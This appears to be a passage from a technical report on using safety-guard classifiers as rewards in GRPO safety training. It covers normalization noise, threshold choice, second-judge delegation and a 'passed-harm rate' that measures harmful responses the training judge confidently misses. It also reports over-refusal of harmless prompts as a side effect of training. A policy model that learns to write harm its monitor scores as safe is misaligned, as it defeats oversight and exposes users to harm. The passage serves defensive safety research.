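Normalization can also amplify trivial differences between responses, a problem that counting zero-signal groups doesn't reveal. Suppose the policy writes eight nearly identical refusals, and the guard gives them unsafe probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0012, 0.0014, 0.0016, 0.0018, 0.0021, 0.0025 and 0.0030. With the reward $1-p$, the standard deviation is 0.0006. The first refusal gets an advantage of +1.30 and the last gets −1.85, which is close to the −2.18 that a response at $p = 0.97$ received in the earlier group of eight. The policy is then trained on how the guard reacts to small changes in wording or punctuation.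 A verdict reward would have given all eight refusals the same score, so the group would have produced no update.

The effect is clearest in the smallest groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the group's spread keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds a related distortion when models learn to state the probability of a random event. The division gives more weight to rewards from groups with a smaller spread, which biases the advantages in a way that depends on the current policy.

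It is hard to say how much of the dense signal in Lee and colleagues' runs was of this kind, but the Qwen runs offer some evidence. In the second half of the two runs with Jev's probability, Qwen3Guard judged 4.5% and 3.7% of the responses harmful. At those rates, at most 31% and 26% of the groups can have contained a harmful response, yet 60% of groups had unequal rewards over the whole run. In many of the groups with a signal, the rewards probably differed between responses that the reference judge considered safe. Some of those differences may have been useful, for instance between a plain refusal and a borderline answer, but others may have been noise.

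A smoothing constant can limit how much normalization inflates tiny score differences. Mroueh divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, and plots results for $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. In the refusal example, this value cuts every advantage to about a fifth, so −1.85 becomes −0.36. Advantages in a group with a spread of 0.06 barely change. The constant works as a noise floor, and a developer can choose it by scoring paraphrases of one refusal and measuring how much $p$ varies.

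### When no signal is the right outcome

If the policy refuses a request for a nerve agent eight times out of eight, there is nothing to fix, and a zero-signal group is the right result. If it complies eight times out of eight, the group is just as silent. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* calls the first case saturation and treats the second as the serious failure. In its preliminary experiments with binary safety rewards, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. The two cases are easy to tell apart in the logs, since the mean reward is 1 in one and 0 in the other, but a single "zero-signal share" adds them together. (A mean of 1 can also hide eight harmful responses that the guard missed.)

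An all-unsafe group isn't quite inert, because other terms in the objective still act on it. Some developers add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for varied output. The same paper proves that when every reachable response is unsafe and earns the same reward, training with both a bonus and a KL penalty pulls the policy towards

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

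where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. If the two weights are equal and the reference policy has two harmful answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, they move to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy becomes no safer, and its harmful answers become more diverse. In experiments on harmful prompts that the policy kept answering, the variety of meaning among unsafe responses rose throughout training. Without a bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the pull is simply back to the reference.

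A probability reward gives some signal even when every response in a group is unsafe. If $p$ ranges from 0.90 to 0.99, the update favours the response at 0.90, which may be a step towards safety or only a vaguer set of instructions. *Rethinking GRPO* uses a more direct remedy, adding a term that raises the probability of a prepared safe response to each harmful prompt. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts also rose, from 10.2% to 14.4%. In the same tests, three published methods that try to repair vanishing advantages without supplying safe answers did no better on average than plain GRPO.

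### Dropping uniform groups and enlarging groups

Mathematics training has the same problem, since the responses in a group can be all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards the prompts where this happens and samples new ones until the batch is full. In its ablation, adding this step raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any component.

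The gain from dynamic sampling doesn't always last. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that after accuracy peaked, around step 75, a run with it improved less than a run without it.

Sampling costs rise steeply as a policy becomes consistent. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many responses to one prompt it takes, on average, to see at least one success and one failure:

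$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 1$$

This is 3 responses at $q = 0.5$, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.01. Each of Lee and colleagues' runs used about 3,840 groups on harmful prompts. If only 8% of groups are mixed, getting that many mixed groups would take 48,000 harmful prompts, ten times the 4,800 in their pool.

In safety training, dynamic sampling can also keep the wrong groups. Llama Guard 3 has a false-alarm rate of 3.5% on WildGuardTest. If it flagged a perfectly safe policy's responses at that rate, and the errors were independent, about 25% of the groups would be mixed because of false alarms. Dynamic sampling would discard the groups that were judged correctly and train on the ones with false alarms. It also discards prompts where every response is unsafe, which is where the policy most needs to change.

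Dense rewards need a different filter, because exact ties are less common. Peng and colleagues drop a prompt if all its rewards are 0 or if all exceed a threshold. With the reward $1-p$ and a threshold of 0.95, this filter removes the eight refusals above, since all their rewards are at least 0.997. It keeps a group in which every response is unsafe, unless all the rewards are exactly 0.

Other filters measure the spread directly. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) requires the variance of a group's rewards to exceed a set value. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains models for both accuracy and speed, drops groups whose speeds are nearly tied. Its run without the filter learned more slowly and eventually collapsed. For a guard's probabilities, a minimum standard deviation of 0.01 would remove the refusal group and keep a group with the typical spread of 0.06.

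Larger groups are more likely to be mixed. At $q = 0.01$, the chance is 8% with 8 responses, 15% with 16 and 47% with 64. But larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so a budget of 256 responses per step gives, on average, about 2.5 mixed groups of 8, 2.4 of 16 or 1.9 of 64. Group size mainly changes the weights. One unsafe response among 64 gets an advantage of −7.9, compared with −2.65 for one among 8. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observes the same pattern in mathematics training, where most advantages shrink towards zero as accuracy rises while a few failures get very large negative ones. It warns that such updates can be unstable.

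### Baselines from outside the group

A group whose responses all get the same verdict gives no training signal only because GRPO compares each response with its own group. *Batch-wide normalization* compares it with every response in the batch. In a batch of 32 groups where 31 are entirely safe and one is entirely unsafe, the mean verdict reward is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so each response in the unsafe group gets an advantage of −5.57 and every other response gets +0.18. The policy learns to avoid the responses it wrote for the unsafe group's prompt, but the update doesn't show it what to write instead. Batch-wide normalization also keeps noise small, because eight near-identical refusals get almost the same advantage.

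When advantages are computed across a batch, the prompt itself affects them. Guards score even a blank response as riskier after a harmful prompt. This bias largely cancels within a group of responses to the same prompt, but across a batch it would lower the advantage of whatever the policy writes after a harmful prompt, including good refusals.

PPO's baseline comes from a learned *critic* and depends on the prompt, so PPO can still produce a training signal when every response in a group earns the same reward. If all eight responses earn 0 and the critic predicted 0.3, each advantage is −0.3. The signal fades as the critic learns to predict 0 for this prompt, so a critic helps most while its predictions are still wrong. Mroueh notes that many PPO implementations also standardize the advantages, so a developer who switches from GRPO to PPO should check whether the code does this and over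 which responses.

### Scores at every token

"Dense" can also mean that a reward is given at every token instead of once at the end. A probability reward is dense only in the first sense, because GRPO treats all the tokens in a response alike. If a 400-token answer contains one dangerous sentence, the tokens in its harmless greeting get the same penalty as the tokens in that sentence.

A token-level signal needs an estimate of how risk changes as the text grows. Let $C_k$ be the probability that the finished response will be unsafe, given its first $k$ tokens. ProbGuard, the guard that Huang and colleagues built to stop harmful responses early, estimates this quantity. A natural reward for token $k$ is the drop in risk that it causes:

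$$r_k = C_{k-1} - C_k$$

Suppose the risk is 0.30 before the policy writes anything. It rises to 0.70 after "Sure," falls to 0.10 after "but I can't give instructions for that", and reaches 0 at the end. If the reward for each stretch is the drop in risk, the three rewards are −0.40, +0.60 and +0.10. They add up to 0.30, the difference between the first and last risks, because the intermediate risks cancel. The total is positive because the response ends safely, but "Sure," still gets a penalty for making harm more likely.

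If a safe ending is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0, and the risk estimate $C_k$ is exact for the current policy, then the reward $r_k$ equals the advantage of token $k$. Such an estimator would replace the critic that PPO has to learn.

ProbGuard is some way from that ideal. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B on one dataset, its expected calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for Qwen3Guard-stream, which also scores partial text. But Huang and colleagues trained it on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens and tested it on up to 20, while the responses a language model writes during training can run to 512. Each of ProbGuard's training targets was estimated from 16 sampled continuations. These estimates differed from ones based on 128 continuations by about 0.07 (root mean square), which is probably more than most single tokens change the risk.

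ProbGuard takes the policy's next-token probabilities as input as well as the sampled text, so the same text could get a different reward after the policy is updated. This breaks the policy gradient's assumption that a text's reward doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. A variant that uses only the text would avoid this problem and was nearly as accurate on Qwen3-8B.

Computing time is another obstacle. ProbGuard took 36.4 seconds to score 1,000 ten-token prefixes. One of Lee and colleagues' training steps produces up to 131,000 prefixes. Scoring that many separately at ProbGuard's speed would take about 80 minutes, while their whole step takes roughly 72 seconds. A guard that scores every position in one pass would remove most of this time.

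Token-level scores don't help with an all-unsafe group either. If the policy always gives a harmful answer to a prompt, the exact risk stays at 1 from before the first token through the last, so every token gets a reward of zero.

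## Choosing a threshold

Developers use the word "threshold" for two settings. The decision threshold is the unsafe probability $p$ above which a response counts as unsafe. The confidence threshold is the value of $\max(p, 1-p)$ below which a response goes to a second judge.

At Jev's confidence threshold of 0.93, every response with $p$ from 0.07 up to 0.93 goes to the second judge. Lee and colleagues call this range the delegation band. Moving the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 changes nothing, because responses between those values go to the second judge either way.

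### Weighing misses against false alarms

A calibrated guard lets a developer derive the decision threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let a false alarm cost $C_{FA}$ and a miss cost $C_{miss}$. Passing a response as safe costs $p\,C_{miss}$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{FA} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

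If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Of ten responses with $p = 0.1$, one is harmful on average. Passing all ten gives one miss on average, and flagging all ten gives nine false alarms, so the two choices are equally bad. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example where false alarms are four times as bad as misses and the threshold is 0.8.

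The same error can be worse for one response than for another. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which credits the formula to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, notes that each item can have its own threshold. Separate thresholds are one way to bring severity back into the reward. If missing a working poison recipe is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for that category is 0.001, while the threshold for specialized advice might stay at 0.5.

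However, GRPO doesn't weight misses and false alarms by how much the developer thinks each matters. In a group of eight, a flagged response gets an advantage of −2.65 if it is the only one flagged and −1.00 if four are flagged. The threshold controls how often each error happens, but the rest of the group determines how much an error affects the update.

### Thresholds for a miscalibrated guard

The formula gives a frequency of harm, which the guard's $p$ may not match. Suppose a guard's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be. Responses that it scores at 0.1 are then harmful 25% of the time, so a developer who sets the threshold at 0.1 accepts a much higher risk than intended. The right threshold for this guard is 0.012, where the true frequency is 10%.

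The developer can lower the threshold to 0.012, or keep it at 0.1 and fit a temperature of 2. Both give the same verdicts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which compares guards and general-purpose models on seven safety benchmarks, describes the benefit of temperature scaling as interpretable thresholds.

With a single threshold, only calibration near that threshold matters. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a classifier can be very poorly calibrated at all other scores and still make the right decisions. A developer with a small labelling budget should therefore label responses that score near the candidate threshold rather than rely on a low average calibration error.

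There is some evidence that a threshold of 0.5 is too high for common guards. On *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma peaked at thresholds of around 0.1. That would be surprisingly low for a calibrated guard. F1 is twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item with harm probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. A calibrated guard with a best F1 of 0.8 would therefore reach it at a threshold of 0.4. A peak near 0.1 suggests that many responses with low scores were harmful. Hu's results also support this. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though part of ShieldGemma's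 miss rate is due to its rules covering only four types of harm.

A developer can also choose a threshold without the formula by testing candidates on labelled examples. For each candidate, they add up the errors, weighted by how serious each type is, and they choose the threshold with the lowest total. *FlexGuard* (2026), a guard that outputs a risk score from 0 to 100, supports a similar search, which by default picks the threshold with the highest F1. Without labels, it uses fixed thresholds of 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose enforcement.

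Thresholds don't transfer between guards. *PGuard* (2026) fits a separate threshold for each guard and each category of harm. For one health category, the threshold was 41% for one guard and 99% for another built on the same base model.

### What a cut teaches the policy

A threshold of 0.5 does not reward an improvement from $p = 0.9$ to $p = 0.55$, because both responses earn 0. It also gives responses at 0.45 and 0.001 the same reward of 1. The threshold therefore determines which improvements the policy can learn from.

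The table shows three thresholds applied to three example groups of eight responses. In the early-training group, the unsafe probabilities $p$ are 0.40, 0.75, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The middle group, taken from the comparison of formulas, has probabilities from 0.001 to 0.97. In the late-training group, seven responses have $p$ of 0.04 or less and one has 0.30. Each cell gives the number of responses that count as safe, followed by the advantages of the safe and unsafe responses.

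| Group | Cut at 0.1 | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 safe, no signal | 1 safe: +2.65 / −0.38 | 3 safe: +1.29 / −0.77 |
| Middle | 5 safe: +0.77 / −1.29 | 6 safe: +0.58 / −1.73 | 7 safe: +0.38 / −2.65 |
| Late | 7 safe: +0.38 / −2.65 | 8 safe, no signal | 8 safe, no signal |

The low cut gives the early group no signal, since even its best response counts as unsafe. The high cut gives a signal, but it encourages the responses at 0.75 and 0.85, which are probably harmful. In the late group, only the low cut gives a signal, and it penalizes only one response, which has a 70% chance of being harmless. A developer could start with a high cut and lower it during training, but the verdict runs by Lee and colleagues kept the cut at 0.5, so they don't show whether this helps.

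A cut still puts some pressure on responses well below it, because the policy's responses vary and some cross it. The pressure fades as crossings become rare. Suppose the log-odds of the policy's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With a cut at 0.5, about 31% of the responses cross it and get no reward if the mean is −1 ($p = 0.27$), but only 2.3% do if the mean is −4 ($p = 0.018$). With a cut at 0.1, the mean has to fall to −6.2 ($p = 0.002$) before the share crossing it drops to 2.3%.

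### When harmful responses become rare

As training succeeds, the share of the guard's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct falls, even if the guard is as good as before. If a share $h$ of responses is harmful, and the guard catches a share $r$ of the harmful responses and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of correct alarms (the *precision*) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r h}{r h + f(1-h)}$$

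The table uses a guard that catches 80% of harmful responses and flags 2% of harmless ones.

| Share of responses that are harmful | 17% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right | 89% | 82% | 68% | 55% | 29% |

Out of 1,000 responses at a harm rate of 17%, this guard catches 136 harmful ones and raises about 17 false alarms. At 1%, it catches 8 and raises about 20, so most of the penalties fall on harmless responses. Harm rates do fall during training. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, which trained Llama with Jev's probability as the reward, Qwen3Guard judged 10.3% of the responses to harmful prompts harmful in the first 50 steps and 3.0% in the second half of the run.

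*Classifier Calibration* gives a correction for such shifts. If a classifier is calibrated for a ratio $r_1$ of harmful to harmless items and the ratio changes to $r_2$, the new threshold is $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ when misses and false alarms are equally bad. For example, when the harm rate falls from 17% to 1%, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the same fall raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.69.

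This correction assumes that the remaining harmful responses resemble the earlier ones, but training mostly removes those with high guard scores. Raising the threshold would let through even more of the low-scoring ones that remain. It would also remove the signal from groups late in training, where only a low threshold separates the responses.

Hu's formula for the average cost per item makes the trade-off explicit:

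$$R = (1-h)\,\mathrm{FA} + h\,\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

Here FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates, and $\lambda$ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B had a false-alarm rate of 27.2% and a miss rate of 7.5%, while OLMo-2-7B had 9.8% and 54.1%. With $\lambda = 10$ and 10% of items harmful, Gemma's weighted error per item is 0.32 and OLMo's is 0.63. When only 3% are harmful, OLMo does better, with 0.26 against Gemma's 0.29. Lowering the threshold on a single guard also gives more false alarms and fewer misses, so the best threshold can change during a training run as the share of harmful items changes.

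### Selecting a confidence threshold on 100 items

Lee and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using a rule they fixed in advance. They took 100 human-labelled items from WildGuardTest, covering harmful and harmless responses to adversarial and ordinary prompts. They then chose the smallest threshold at which the guard's verdicts on the items above it were at least 0.95 accurate. This gave thresholds of 0.93 for Jev 1.13.0, with an accuracy of 0.959, and 0.99 for WildGuard.

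Accuracy measured on a hundred items can vary a lot by chance. For example, an accuracy of 0.959 could come from three errors among 73 confident items, and one more error would lower it to 0.945, which fails the rule. The 95% confidence interval for 70 correct out of 73 runs from about 0.89 to 0.99. The rule also treats all errors the same, so it sets no separate limit on confident misses.

When Jev moved to version 1.14.0, applying the rule again would have lowered the threshold to 0.86. Lee and colleagues kept 0.93 because the change rested on one or two items, and a looser threshold would have sent fewer responses to the second judge without any real change in Jev. Their protocol replaces a threshold only when it no longer satisfies the rule, and 0.93 still gave an accuracy of 0.973 with the new version. They also rescored all 4,324 offline test items for $0.14. The two versions agreed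 on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items in each dataset, and confident misses on WildGuardTest fell from 30 to 29.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how much chance matters when a threshold comes from about 100 labels. They used Jev mostly to choose the better of two answers and sent uncertain cases to a stronger model, aiming to lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using the stronger model alone. For each labelled item, $d_i$ is −1 if only the stronger model was right, +1 if only the combined system was right, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule accepts a threshold if the average $\bar d$ is at least −0.02. The stricter rule subtracts a margin for sampling error:

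$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and $n$ is the number of items. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simple rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, so the stricter rule chose 0.95. With the simple rule, the risk of losing more than two points on new data was about 45%, and with the stricter one it was about 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) pursues the same aim with methods that control a monitor's error rate either on average or with high probability.

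The right threshold also depends on the data. To stay within half a point of the stronger model, Li and colleagues did not need to consult it at all on one benchmark, but they needed a threshold of 0.8 on another and 0.99 on a third. A threshold fitted to WildGuardTest may therefore not suit the policy's responses by the end of training.

If the costs are known, they also determine the confidence threshold. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $C_{err}$, a call to the second judge costs $C_{call}$, and the second judge is always right. If the first judge's confidence is $c$, calling the second is worthwhile when $(1-c)\,C_{err} > C_{call}$, so the threshold is $1 - C_{call}/C_{err}$. A threshold of 0.93 implies that a wrong verdict costs as much as about 14 calls, and a threshold of 0.99 implies 100 calls.

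### The price of a stricter confidence threshold

For Jev, Lee and colleagues report what a threshold of 0.99 would do on the 1,609 WildGuardTest responses.

| Responses sent to a second judge | Confident misses | Share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% (threshold 0.93) | 30 | 11.2% |
| 30% | 15 | 5.6% |
| 63% (threshold 0.99) | 5 | 1.9% |

Going from 19.4% to 30% takes about 170 more calls and brings 15 misses into the band, or 11 calls per miss. Going from 30% to 63% takes about 530 more calls and brings in another 10, or 53 calls per miss. Both ratios are optimistic, because the second judge still has to recognize the harm.

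A band can be asymmetric around 0.5. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) used Jev to screen user requests, with a lower threshold of 0.60, an upper threshold of 0.80, and a check on the output for requests in between. The system answered 12.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 14.5% for a single cut at 0.765 with the same 4.0% refusal rate on harmless requests. It reviewed only 3.0% of all requests. The paper tuned the thresholds on the same data that it used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new requests.

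### Training with a second judge

In Lee and colleagues' delegation runs, GPT-4o mini judged the responses to harmful prompts that fell in Jev's band. The table compares these runs with runs that used Jev's probability alone. Each pair of figures gives the results for two random seeds after 300 steps.

| Policy and reward | HarmBench attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on XSTest's safe prompts |
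|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, Jev alone | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 6.0% / 7.2% |
| Llama, Jev and second judge | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 8.0% / 5.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen, Jev alone | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 10.0% / 20.8% |
| Qwen, Jev and second judge | 6.0% / 23.7% | 74.3% / 17.7% | 10.0% / 6.8% |

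On Llama, the second judge lowered attack success in both seeds, but the confidence intervals overlap with those of the runs without it. The rise in refusals on OR-Bench-Hard is clearer, since it occurs in both seeds and the intervals don't overlap. On Qwen, the second seed ended close to the untrained model on both measures, although its attack success had been 10.7% at step 200. The first Llama run swung even more, from 51.0% attack success at step 100 to 2.7% at step 200. With only two seeds and swings this large, the final figures are weak evidence about whether delegation reduces attack success.

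The second judge, GPT-4o mini, often flagged harmless responses inside the band, which helps explain the extra refusals. During the Llama runs, it flagged 62% to 72% of the responses that the reference judge counted as harmful. A human audit included 40 responses from the band, taken from the end of two runs with Jev alone. GPT-4o mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful responses and 18 of the 31 harmless ones (58.1%), so only 7 of its 25 flags were correct. A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 8 of the harmful responses and 8 of the harmless ones.

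If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, GPT-4o mini's errors on these 40 responses add up to 2 × 9 + 18 = 36. Flagging all 40 would produce 31 false alarms, for a total of 31, so using GPT-4o mini as the second judge was worse than flagging everything. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors add up to 17. Nine harmful responses are too few for precise estimates, but a developer can do the same calculation on a larger sample before paying for a second judge. Lee and colleagues made a similar check for refusals and found that GPT-4o mini was right on only 27% to 37% of the items where Jev was uncertain, so they never delegated the refusal reward.

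Delegation also doesn't correct confident misses, because they fall outside the band and aren't sent to the second judge. A threshold of 0.99 would send it more misses, but it may pass them too. The human audit found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others.

Training with a second judge has worked better for helpfulness. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a small model that compares pairs of responses, and sent the pairs it was uncertain about to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without DeepSeek-R1, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the uncertain pairs (18.3% of the total), and 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random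 pairs. The gains are small, but sending uncertain pairs beat sending random ones at all three thresholds they tried on this benchmark.

Two design differences may explain the contrast. First, Xu and colleagues measure how far a pair is from the small model's training data and distinguish this from disagreement among people, which a stronger judge can't resolve. Jev's confidence doesn't separate the two. Second, DeepSeek-R1 could call a tie, which gave both responses the same credit, whereas GPT-4o mini had to answer yes or no on every borderline response, and each answer became a reward of 0 or 1.

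## Experiments comparing verdict rewards with probability rewards

Verdict rewards leave many groups without a signal, and probability rewards can amplify noise in groups with no real differences to learn from. Only training runs can show which problem is worse in practice. Lee and colleagues trained one model twice, once with the probability from the judge Jev as the reward and once with its verdict. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison using the scores and labels of IBM's Granite Guardian. Jiang and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with their own reward model, CSRM, and did not test a verdict reward. They make the strongest claim about whether guard probabilities suit reinforcement learning at all.

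### The same judge with and without a cut

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. On harmful prompts, one version received a reward of $1-p$ from Jev, and the other received 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They ran each version with two random seeds, which also set the order of the prompts.

Both versions used the same KL weight, learning rate and prompts. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the pool. On the other 60%, the verdict and probability runs used the same continuous reward, which was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal.

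| Llama after 300 steps | HarmBench attack success | StrongREJECT score | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 0.018 | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 0.009 / 0.013 | 25.6% / 15.7% | 6.0% / 7.2% |
| Jev's verdict | 16.3% / 16.7% | 0.021 / 0.022 | 9.0% / 24.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% |

(StrongREJECT is a set of 313 harmful prompts with its own grader, and lower scores are safer.)

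With the first seed, the probability run gave 12 harmful answers to HarmBench's 300 requests and the verdict run gave 49. With the second seed, the counts were 46 and 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On StrongREJECT, the verdict runs ended slightly worse than the untrained model, though all of these scores are close to zero. The verdict runs refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts with both seeds, but on OR-Bench-Hard, which run refused fewer depended on the seed.

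Lee and colleagues tested each run at three points, including the final step, and attack success changed a lot between them. The table also includes the runs that used GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict on every harmful prompt.

| HarmBench attack success | Seed | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | first | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| | second | 3.3% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
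| Jev's verdict | first | 30.7% | 23.0% | 16.3% |
| | second | 18.3% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict | first | 4.0% | 27.3% | 6.0% |
| | second | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

At all six matching points, the run rewarded with Jev's probability had a lower attack success rate than the run rewarded with Jev's verdict, with averages of 7.3% and 18.7%. These points are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because they come from two pairs of runs and the checkpoints of one run share earlier training.

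The two runs with GPT-4o mini's verdict as the reward finished at 6.0% and 7.7%, a better average than the runs with Jev's probability. But at step 100 of the second run, the policy gave harmful answers to nearly three quarters of the test requests. Stopping there instead of at step 300 would have led to the opposite conclusion about this reward.

The verdict runs may also have learned less in the same time. Only 8% of their harmful-prompt groups gave a training signal, while the KL penalty applied to every group. In the first seed, attack success under Jev's verdict was still falling by about seven points per hundred steps when training ended. Lee and colleagues didn't train it longer or retune the KL weight for each reward, so their result only compares the rewards at equal settings, and a tuned verdict reward might do better.

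They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, but never with Jev's verdict as the reward. The closest comparison is with GPT-4o mini's verdict. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 17.0% and 19.7% of the time after training with that verdict, against 5.3% and 4.7% with Jev's probability. This comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward.

### Harm that the judge passes

Attack success measures the policy on test requests. It doesn't reveal whether the policy has learned to write harmful text that its judge scores as safe. For that, Lee and colleagues used the *passed-harm rate*. They had a separate *reference judge*, which never affects the reward, label the responses that the policy wrote during training. The rate is

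$$\text{passed-harm rate} = \frac{\text{harmful responses that the training judge passes with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{all responses to harmful prompts}}$$

where "harmful" is the reference judge's opinion and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold, 0.93 for Jev. The rate is also the product of two other quantities, the share of responses that are harmful and the share of those harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. The two can move in opposite directions. If training removes the obvious harm first, a larger share of what remains will be harm that the judge misses, even while the total amount falls. A rising share is therefore compatible with a policy that is getting safer. A rising passed-harm rate means that there is more of this harm than before.

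The main reference was Qwen3Guard, with controversial responses counted as safe. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. The table gives their rates for Llama as counts per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts.

| Reward | Seed | Harmful, early | Confidently passed, early | Harmful, late | Confidently passed, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | first | 1,030 | 148 | 300 | 54 |
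| | second | 1,390 | 174 | 400 | 130 |
| Jev's verdict | first | 1,710 | 241 | 1,650 | 393 |
| | second | 1,950 | 200 | 1,240 | 374 |

In the first seed with the probability reward, the share of harmful responses that Jev passed rose from 14% early on to 18% later, but harmful responses became so much rarer that the passed-harm rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. With the verdict reward, the passed-harm rate rose by 1.5 percentage points in one seed and 1.7 in the other. Harmful responses barely declined in the run with the 1.5-point rise.

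The passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability. Five runs used the plain probability reward on Llama, three of them with a different KL weight or learning rate. Two used the same reward on Qwen, and four added a term for helpfulness. The fall was statistically significant in seven of the 11 runs. Lee and colleagues computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, because the eight answers to one prompt aren't independent. They also used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a second reference judge, and by its labels the rate fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

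The GRPO formula suggests why training with the verdict reward did not reduce this harm. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals at $p = 0.001$ and the eighth is a harmful answer at $p = 0.04$. Jev confidently passes all eight, so the verdict reward gives each a 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. With $1-p$, the rewards are 0.999 and 0.96, and after normalization the harmful answer gets an advantage of −2.65. This is the same advantage it would get under the verdict reward if Jev had flagged it and passed the rest.

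This works only if Jev scores the harmful responses it misses a little higher than it scores a refusal. Its offline results are consistent with that, since 25 of the 30 harmful WildGuardTest responses that it passed at a threshold of 0.93 had a $p$ above 0.01. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The same normalization also magnifies meaningless differences.

### How firm the rise under the verdict reward is

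Lee and colleagues split the harmful prompts by topic after seeing the results. GPT-4o mini had labelled 479 of the 4,800 harmful prompts as medical or mental-health questions. On those, the passed-harm rate under Jev's verdict rose significantly, by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On the other prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, and neither rise was significant.

Most of the increase came from prompts that were not about health, although the rise on those prompts is too small to separate from noise. Health prompts contributed a third or a little more. They make up a tenth of the pool, so their rise of 5.2 points adds about 0.5 points to the overall rate, and the other prompts add about 1.0. The starting rate for health prompts is also uncertain, because the early window of each run had only 54 to 59 of them.

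The size of the measured increase also depends on the reference judge. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the overall passed-harm rate under Jev's verdict rose from 1.42% to 1.98% in one seed and from 1.49% to 2.16% in the other. The direction is the same, but the rise is less than half as large, and these labels show no significant change on health prompts.

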